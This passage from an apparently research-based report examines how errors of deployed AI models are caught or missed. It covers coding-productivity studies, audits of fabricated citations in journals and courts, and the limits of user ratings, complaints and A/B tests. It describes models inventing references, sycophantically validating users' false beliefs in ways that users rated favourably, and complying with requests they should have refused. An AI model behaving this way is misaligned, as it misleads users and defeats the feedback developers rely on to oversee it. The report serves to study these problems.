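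METR says in its survey report that it knows of no study other than the 2025 trial that has collected both survey and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure. Other evidence on the gap comes from comparing different studies. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found that results based on developers' opinions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests gave substantially more neutral and negative results. The studies differ in tasks, tools and participants, so comparing them doesn't show how far off any one person's estimate is.

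### More code, but how much more software?

Other researchers have measured output instead of opinion. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes it has accepted. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

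At one company, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper limit than an industry average.

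This is strong evidence that current tools increase the amount of code a company produces, but people at the company reviewed less of that code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so this measure can miss subtle errors, which become easier to miss as people review less code. He and colleagues also say that none of their checks measures the value of the added code. Spending on AI per pull request rose more than tenfold.

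*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found signs of less thorough review, based on between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share of non-AI pull requests that another person reviewed held steady at about 80%, but human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, although longer code could also lower the ratio.

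Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at whether the extra code turns into finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

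They attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version, in which both start at 1 and count equally, is

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

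Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also don't cover software that companies build for internal use.

The real gain may still be much larger at companies that use AI most heavily. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

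These output studies don't compare people's beliefs with results, but they suggest one way an honest user could overestimate the benefit. Developers see code appear much faster than before, but they don't see how long it waits for a colleague's review or whether anyone downloads the finished app.

### What renewals and satisfaction surveys can show

After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed the group down. Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers kept using it only because they misjudged its effect on their speed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and people may reasonably pay for that. A renewal shows that the customer expects the tool to be worth its price, but it doesn't show whether the reason is speed, comfort or a false impression of speed.

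At the trial's rate of $150 an hour, a developer who believes that AI saves 20 minutes on a 100-minute task thinks it saves $50. If it actually adds 19 minutes, it costs $47.50. A manager who relies on developers' estimates could renew the subscription, or even buy more, because of that false impression alone.

Satisfaction with an AI tool is a poor guide to how much time people say it saves them. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving half an hour, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. Some surveys also can't record a loss of productivity. Wittig and colleagues point out that people who disagree with the statement that a tool improves their productivity may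 mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse.

How much people use a tool can also mislead a buyer. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of code written up to the end of 2024, in which less experienced programmers used AI the most but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. Research on newer tools found similar gains across most levels of seniority.

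Surveys and renewals can still show whether people like a tool, and they will probably expose one that fails constantly. They are much less likely to expose errors that fooled raters. The developers in METR's trial knew about the faults they were repairing and still misjudged how much time the repairs took. A user who misses an error spends no time repairing it, and one who stops checking answers saves time immediately. A tool whose mistakes are harder to see can therefore feel faster than one whose mistakes are obvious.

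## How long do fabricated citations survive, and who finds them?

Fabricated citations, which are references to works or court decisions that do not exist, are probably the best natural test of whether people catch a model's errors after release. A reader can usually search for the title and find out in a minute or two whether the cited work exists, whereas most wrong answers take some expertise to judge, and experts may disagree about them. Researchers can also run this check by computer on millions of published references, so they can count errors that nobody has complained about.

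These errors also look right. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine an invented 2022 article on single-session mental-health treatment. The listed authors are real and have published together, the journal exists, and the page numbers are plausible for the volume. The DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, begins the way that journal's DOIs do. A rater who doesn't look the article up has no reason to mark the answer down.

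Audits from 2026 contradict a suggestion, passed on by Walters and Wilder in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), that fabricated references were unlikely to be a problem in the final versions of published articles.

### Counting references that don't exist

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three archives of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) and from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles. The preprint archives were arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computer science, bioRxiv, which covers biology, and SSRN, which covers social science and law. The search for each reference had four steps:

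1. Software extracted the title and looked for a close match in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. Software extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. The researchers looked up what remained on Google Scholar. References that they still couldn't verify counted as unmatched.

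An unmatched reference may still be real. Some have odd formatting, and others cite works that the databases don't hold. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier rate as the normal level of such failures and subtract it:

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That amounts to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month. Almost two thirds of them were in PubMed Central, where the estimate is based on a 10% sample of papers. If the trend held until December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

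The method estimates a total but doesn't show that any particular reference is fake. It also assumes that ordinary failures continued at their old rate. If authors began citing more material that the databases lack, the excess would grow even without AI. But the excess was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual manuscripts, so language models are probably the main cause.

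The estimate may also be too low. It covers only invented titles, so it can miss a real title with the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found a reference whose title and venue were correct but whose listed authors were all wrong. Zhao and colleagues' last step also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so a fabricated reference that other authors have copied can pass as real.

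Most of the affected papers contain only a few suspect references. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A reader who spot-checks two or three references in a typical affected paper will probably find only real ones.

### What moderators and journals let through

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that their rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times that of accepted manuscripts. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references in submissions passed moderation. Moderation isn't designed to check reference lists, so most of the other 21.2% were probably kept out because their manuscripts were rejected for other flaws.

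They traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after peer review and editing.

Multiplying the two rates gives 67%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many fabricated references survive both stages, because the rates come from different groups of manuscripts. The first rate describes how arXiv's moderators treat papers mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and the second describes how journals treat papers in biology. To get a combined rate, researchers would have to follow the same manuscripts from preprint submission to journal publication.

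The 85.3% also leaves out rejection, the journals' most effective response, because a preprint that no journal accepts has no published version to trace. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that in January 2026 she rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions because of fake references. Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software, says its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large proportion of them. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and a flagged citation isn't always fake. Still, both findings can be true if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but rarely correct the references in those they accept. A rejected author can also submit the paper to a journal that doesn't check references.

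Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates of fabricated citations in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, but no steady trend in between.

### How far the audits agree

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published a separate audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), it covered 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

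For the *Nature* feature, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one publication that didn't seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 remained unclear. If the rate in the full sample held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

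Computer science seems to have higher rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one fabricated citation, and half of those came from the most recent conference. GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, reported 100 fabricated citations in papers that reviewers had already approved for NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

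| Audit | Publications from 2025 | Share with at least one suspect reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedicine | 0.22% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | at least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences | 2.6% |

Differences between fields explain only part of this range, because Topaz's group and Zhao's both studied PubMed Central and still got very different results. Zhao's rate of 0.27% of references, at an average of about 51 references per paper, gives roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in August 2025. Topaz's group found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of that year, about 27 times fewer.

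The *Lancet* figure is probably much too low. The audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of them. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so fakes are likely to be more common among the excluded references. The audit's validation measured how often flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references the audit missed. Zhao's figure could be too high if the normal level of failures has risen. The level of fabrication is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of ten, though both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024.

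### Who notices, and how long it takes

The author who got a fabricated reference from a model has the first chance to catch it, but it is hard to say how often authors do. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested, depending on the model and its date. If the true figure is 20%, the 0.39% on arXiv would be equally consistent with about 2% of references coming from a model and nobody checking them, or with 20% coming from a model and authors removing nine fakes out of ten.

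Authors who say they checked their references can still miss a fabricated one. Early in 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an automatic alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it listed *Nature* as the journal and the DOI didn't lead to his work. He reported it in January on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped find references, that the team had verified them all independently, and that this one had slipped in during drafting.

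Cabanac was unusually well placed to notice because the alert took him straight to a false version of his own work. Many fabricated references credit authors who don't exist, so there is no real author to alert. People have found others by looking for them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions a librarian who discovered that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist. A commenter on the Retraction Watch piece claims to have found more than 300 suspicious papers by searching reference lists for works by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

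When Topaz's group did its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. That share isn't permanent. The rate of fabricated citations has risen so fast that many of the papers were less than a year old, and some had been out for only a few weeks. Publishers may not have known about most of them. Still, the figure shows that ordinary readers had prompted very few corrections, even though anyone could have found the problem by searching for the cited title.

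Checking references at scale is also harder than checking one. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for people to check by hand. In *Testing Our Foundations*, only 30 of 464 candidates met the researchers' cautious standard for a fabricated reference. Proving that a work doesn't exist takes longer than finding one that does, particularly if it supposedly appeared in a regional journal in another language.

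Consultancy reports can go through even less outside checking, because clients may trust the firm. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare compliance system, for which Deloitte had charged about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist, and he alerted the press. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's and the government's reviews had missed these errors. In October the government published a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee.

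### Courts, where somebody is paid to look

Lawyers have a strong reason to check the other side's citations, because exposing an invented case can damage their opponent. Fabricated citations should therefore come to light faster in court than in journals, and sometimes they do. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyer found that the borrower's brief cited six invented cases.

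In a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. By 22 August he had admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the fakes.

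But opposing lawyers often don't check citations. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025) describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court discovered on its own that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. The court refused to make the lawyer who filed the brief pay the other side, noting that the other side's lawyers had not alerted it to the problem and seemed to have learned of it from the court. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case whose ruling The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprints, the opposing lawyer admitted that he hadn't reviewed the cases cited against his client. The judge complained that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". According to EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*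 (2026), such decisions don't go as far as requiring lawyers to check an opponent's citations.

Sometimes the judge misses the error too. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reports that a Georgia appeals court vacated a ruling in favor of a party who had apparently relied on invented cases. In California, a trial court signed an order that cited fake authorities. Torres, whose side had drafted the order, challenged it on appeal. EDRM reports that the appeals court agreed the trial court had erred, but held that Torres had given up the right to complain by submitting the order himself.

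Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. In May 2025, Willison (2025) counted 116 cases in it. By October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal data vendor Vaquill. Of the US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database doesn't record who found each error, so it can't show how often opponents found them and how often judges did.

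Courts seem to catch more kinds of error than audits of science can. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were false descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Software that searches for titles would miss most of the false descriptions and quotations. Zhao and colleagues think that real sources cited for claims they don't make are more common in science than invented sources, but nobody has a reliable way to count these miscitations.

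### What caught cases leave out

The 2,184 cases can't show how many filings with fabricated citations courts and opponents have missed. That count is consistent with about 240 missed filings if they catch 90%, and with nearly 20,000 if they catch 10%. The database's growth is also ambiguous, since it could come from more fabrication, closer checking or judges who are more willing to write about the problem. An estimate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, or comparing what two independent reviewers find in the same filings.

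The scientific audits come closer to this because they cover whole collections, including papers that had attracted no complaints. They still depend on an automatic search that can miss fakes, and they count only fakes in papers that were published or posted to a preprint archive.

### Whether developers hear about it

The journal corrected the paper after Cabanac reported the problem on PubPeer, and Deloitte corrected its report after Rudge told the press. Lawyers who find invented cases tell the judge. None of the accounts of these incidents mentions a report to the company that made the model. The developer's steps in the detection chain are not part of what journals and courts do.

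Journals and courts hold the author responsible. Johnston bars authors from resubmitting a paper if she finds a fabricated citation in it. In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, two former journal editors argued for retracting every affected paper, but Topaz told Retraction Watch that correction may be fairer when one or two incidental references are fake. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) focuses on papers whose citations serve as data, such as literature reviews. Among the US court entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment above $1. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38.

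These penalties may make authors and lawyers more careful, but developers learn very little from them. In 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A developer would also want the model version and the prompt to reproduce the fault, but a judge can sanction a lawyer without knowing either.

Researchers have published tests of whether models invent references since 2023, so developers can know about the problem without a court ruling. It is less clear whether they have fixed it. Resnik and Hosseini mention industry reports that ChatGPT's fabrication rate fell after OpenAI added validation steps, but Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that rates of legal hallucination do not consistently fall from one GPT model to the next. The rising counts of fabricated references in journals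 and courts can't settle the question, because they also depend on how many people ask models for references. If four times as many people ask and models invent references half as often, the count still doubles.

Fabricated references that nobody removes can also make later errors harder to find. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that don't seem to exist and are listed only because papers cite them. An author who searches for such a title may take the entry as confirmation that the work exists. Developers also train language models on open-access papers, so a later model may learn the fabricated reference from them.

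## What do ratings, complaints and A/B tests tell a developer?

Journals and courts seldom report the errors they find to the developer, but developers collect feedback inside their own products. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, write a report, correct the model in their next message or ask it to try again. Developers can also run A/B tests, in which they give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare their behavior with that of users on the old version. These channels differ in how much a developer can learn from one signal and in which errors they miss.

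### What each channel records

A thumbs-down shows that something displeased a user. On Claude.ai, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down also shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, so the company can look for the problem. But the rating covers the whole conversation, and one bad answer out of twenty may have prompted it. A written report can name the error but takes more effort to send.

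Users also give feedback without meaning to report anything. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes praise from four kinds of negative feedback. The user may rephrase the request, say the answer is wrong, say how to correct it, or ask for something it left out. Retries are harder to interpret, because the user may just want another draft to choose from.

Few figures exist on how often people use these channels. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives some for OpenAIReview, a public web tool that uses a language model to comment on research papers. Over thirteen weeks it showed users 27,587 comments, and they voted on 690 of them (2.5%), 407 up and 283 down. Most of the users were probably researchers, who have more reason than most people to care whether a criticism is right, so the rate for a general chatbot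 could be quite different.

Users could also mark a comment as resolved, which was meant to show that they had dealt with it. They did this for 24% of the comments they voted up and 41% of those they voted down. Some people were probably using the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with, so a developer who counted every click as a success would have misread some of the clicks.

People seem much readier to complain within the conversation. Liu and colleagues labelled user messages in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later ones, very little of it praise. These conversations aren't a fair sample of chatbot use, because most came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, and someone who leaves after one answer never writes a later message. A developer with millions of conversations would need software to find the feedback. With the researchers' improved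 instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback messages in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Newer models would probably do better.

Even if most later messages contain feedback, most errors may still draw none. A user who asks for six changes to a chart sends six feedback messages, but someone who believes a false answer has no reason to correct it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 interactions from WildChat. Its users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT models. In 79% of the AI's failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

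*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines two such failures. In a "Confidence Trap", the model states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. In a "Walkaway", the user gives up without saying so. In a log, a user caught in a Confidence Trap looks satisfied, and a Walkaway is hard to distinguish from a user who got what they needed and left.

Potts and Sudhof also replaced the old answers with ones from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible. Users never saw the replacement answers, so the share of invisible failures is an estimate based on how people would have reacted.

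### Who rates, and what the totals hide

If people rated answers at random, a small share of ratings would be enough to measure quality. They don't, and the totals alone can't correct for it. Let *q* be the share of answers that are good, *a* the chance that a user rates a good answer, and *b* the chance that a user rates a bad one. If users vote good answers up and bad answers down, then

thumbs-up per answer = q × a

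thumbs-down per answer = (1 − q) × b

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) considers a product on which 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. The developer sees these two totals but has three unknowns. The table shows three situations that would produce the same totals.

| Good answers | Chance that a good answer gets a rating | Chance that a bad answer gets a rating |
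|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 33.3% |

The product could be right 30% of the time or 70% of the time, and a developer would have to check a sample of the answers that nobody rated to find out which. By default, the paper's model assumes that users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, but that figure was not measured.

The formulas also depend on users being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If a wrong answer convinces a user, it may get a thumbs-up, which raises the product's score. So even a developer who knew exactly how often people rate answers would overestimate quality.

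Ratings may also come mainly from unusual conversations. Anthropic thinks people are more likely to rate a conversation that is notably helpful or problematic, so its feedback data probably contain too many of both. An ordinary-looking answer with a small error is less likely to be rated.

Negative votes can be mistaken too, since people are not neutral judges of criticism of their own work. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to sort the 283 downvoted comments by likely reason, and checked a sample by hand. In 109 cases (38.5%), the comment criticised something that wasn't a problem. But in 63 cases (22.3%), the comment was correct and the paper's author apparently dismissed it, although the researchers thought some of these points were minor.

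Judging by the votes, the tool's main weakness seemed to be raising too many false or petty objections. A separate test showed that it also missed errors. When the researchers planted errors in papers, the best version of the tool found 71.6% of them. The public version ran on a different model, so its rate is unknown. Users can't vote down a comment the tool never made, so they can't report a missed error unless they already know about it.

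### When ratings favour the fault

Most people presumably rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have done anything with it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer the best evidence of how this can mislead a developer. They studied conversations on Claude.ai that could leave users less in control of their own beliefs and choices, which they call disempowerment potential. It takes three forms:

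- Reality distortion potential, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In severe cases the model confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- Value judgment distortion potential, where the user leaves moral judgments to the model, for instance by asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential, where the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner a message that the model wrote.

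To measure how common these were, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This was true of all three forms, and the researchers found consistent patterns in every subject area.

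Thumbs-down votes are a poor way for a developer to find these conversations. But the result doesn't show that users prefer false answers as such, because the most common mechanism of reality distortion was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. It also doesn't show how the same people would have rated a franker reply, and people who look to a chatbot for approval may be more generous raters.

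When the user seemed to have acted on the conversation, ratings fell substantially below average for two of the three forms, value judgments and actions. They stayed above average for reality distortion, even though some of these users had apparently ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of what they had come to believe.

The first two do not establish that ratings become reliable once people see the consequences, because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations in which users say they regret following the advice will tend to have poor ratings, and anyone who regretted it but never came back to say so would not be included. Most of the people who acted on a false belief still held it, so they had not learned from the consequences that the model was wrong.

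Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that tended to draw disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with the reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers neither substantially raised nor lowered the share that were disempowering. The prompts were artificial, and choosing among answers to one prompt isn't the same as rating a whole conversation. With those caveats, the reward model was roughly neutral towards a fault that users favoured in their ratings. Feedback from deployment can therefore be worse than the judgments it is supposed to correct, a particular problem when developers use ratings as a reward.

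Changes in ratings over time are also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The models may have got worse in this respect, but the users may also have changed, or become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or the models may have made fewer basic mistakes, in which case people would have sent fewer complaints about those mistakes and everything else would have become a larger share of the feedback.

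### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test avoids the problem of who chooses to rate, because it counts what everyone in each group does. A common measure is retention, the share of users still using the product after some period. Since the developer assigns users to groups at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the new version.

Subtle errors have too small an effect on retention for such a test to detect easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has a million users and 60% of them are still active after four weeks. In 95% of tests, chance alone would produce a difference of no more than

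1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000,000) = 0.0014

or 0.14 percentage points. Now suppose the new version gives 2% of its users a seriously wrong answer that the old one would have got right, and that one in five users who notice such an answer leaves. If all of them notice, retention falls by 0.4 points, which the test would almost certainly detect. If one in ten notices, it falls by 0.04 points, which is well within the range of chance. Each group would need about 11.5 million users before the margin of chance shrank to the size of the effect.

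A change in tone that everybody notices could easily move retention by more than 0.04 points. In the experiments on sycophantic advice described earlier, people were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them. If the new version is more flattering but less accurate, the test may still show a clear gain in retention.

The comparison also misses any error that both versions make. If raters approved the same kind of false answer when both versions were trained, users in the two groups will see it equally often, and retention won't differ because of it. Errors that cause harm only after the test ends, such as bad advice about a pension, won't affect the result either.

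### How much information corrections carry

A correction such as "that function doesn't exist in this version" gives a developer much more information than a vote or a lost customer. Researchers disagree about whether such corrections are enough to improve a model.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training two small models. They collected conversations in which the user had complained about an answer, and had GPT-4o-mini use the complaint to write a better one. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered the original requests without seeing the first answer or the complaint. They then trained each small model separately on each set of new answers. With two models and two sources of conversations, they had four comparisons.

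On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the answers that used the complaints gave better results in three of the four comparisons and about the same result in the fourth. On WildBench, a set of longer and more complex requests from real users, they gave worse results in all four. In the worst case, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often concern things the users hadn't asked for at first, so a model that learns from them may follow clear instructions less closely.

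Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these prompts, they found that people tended to praise the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful but that the usual way of testing it hides this. They asked a larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) to improve faulty answers, with and without feedback. Some answers came from real conversations. Others were good answers in which a language model had planted an error, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition from a command. The same model wrote the feedback on these altered answers.

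An automated check then tested whether each revision had fixed the problem. Separately, a stronger LLM acted as a judge, comparing the two revisions with the option of calling a tie. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the one made without it did not, so the judge should always have preferred the one made with feedback.

| Answers and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
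|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, but a developer who relied on the judge might have concluded that feedback was useless or even harmful, because the judge often favoured revisions that had better style but still contained the error.

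The detail of the feedback mattered too. On a sample of the planted errors, feedback that explained how to fix the problem raised the larger model's success by about 9 points and the smaller model's by about 32. Feedback that only marked the answer as wrong raised them by about 3 and 10 points. A thumbs-down is close to the second kind, so it has some value once someone has noticed the error, but a written correction has much more.

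The results from real conversations are less secure than the table suggests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the automated check with human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for the 63 examples from real conversations. The two can still agree most of the time at that level. If both call 80% of revisions fixed, for instance, chance agreement is 68% and a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to about 76% agreement. Even then, many of the apparent successes are in doubt, and so are the judge's failures, because the same check decided which revision should have won.

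Another problem is that, in the real conversations, the check tested whether the revision did what the user wanted, and the user may have been wrong. If someone "corrects" a true statement and the model gives in, the check can count this as a repair. Only the planted errors rule this out, because the feedback on them was written with knowledge of the error. Those results show that feedback helps when the user has correctly identified the problem, which users often fail to do with errors that fooled raters.

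These results also do not overturn Liu and colleagues' finding about training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise individual answers but did not train them, although they expect their results to hold for training too. A judge that overlooks small corrections might explain why feedback-based answers won few direct comparisons in the earlier study, but it less convincingly explains a large fall in scores on a separate set of questions.

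The two studies agree more on the need to filter feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to select the real user feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. The rest reflected individual taste or circumstance, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A developer who treated every complaint as an error would often change answers that were right for other people.

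### Users' complaints as a test set

Developers can also save the prompts that led to complaints and test new models on them. This requires much less from users than training does, because one complaint is enough to add a prompt to the test set, and staff or software can work out the correct answer.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it reported results on anonymised prompts for which users had flagged factual errors. Individual claims in GPT-5.4's answers were 33% less likely to be false than those in GPT-5.2's, and whole answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. The second figure is lower because an answer that goes from three false claims to two still contains errors.

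OpenAI gave only these relative figures. If false claims were scattered at random and the answers were equally long, the two figures would imply that about 80% of GPT-5.2's answers to these prompts contained an error, and about 65% of GPT-5.4's. Errors probably cluster, so the true shares could be quite different, but these prompts clearly don't represent ordinary use.

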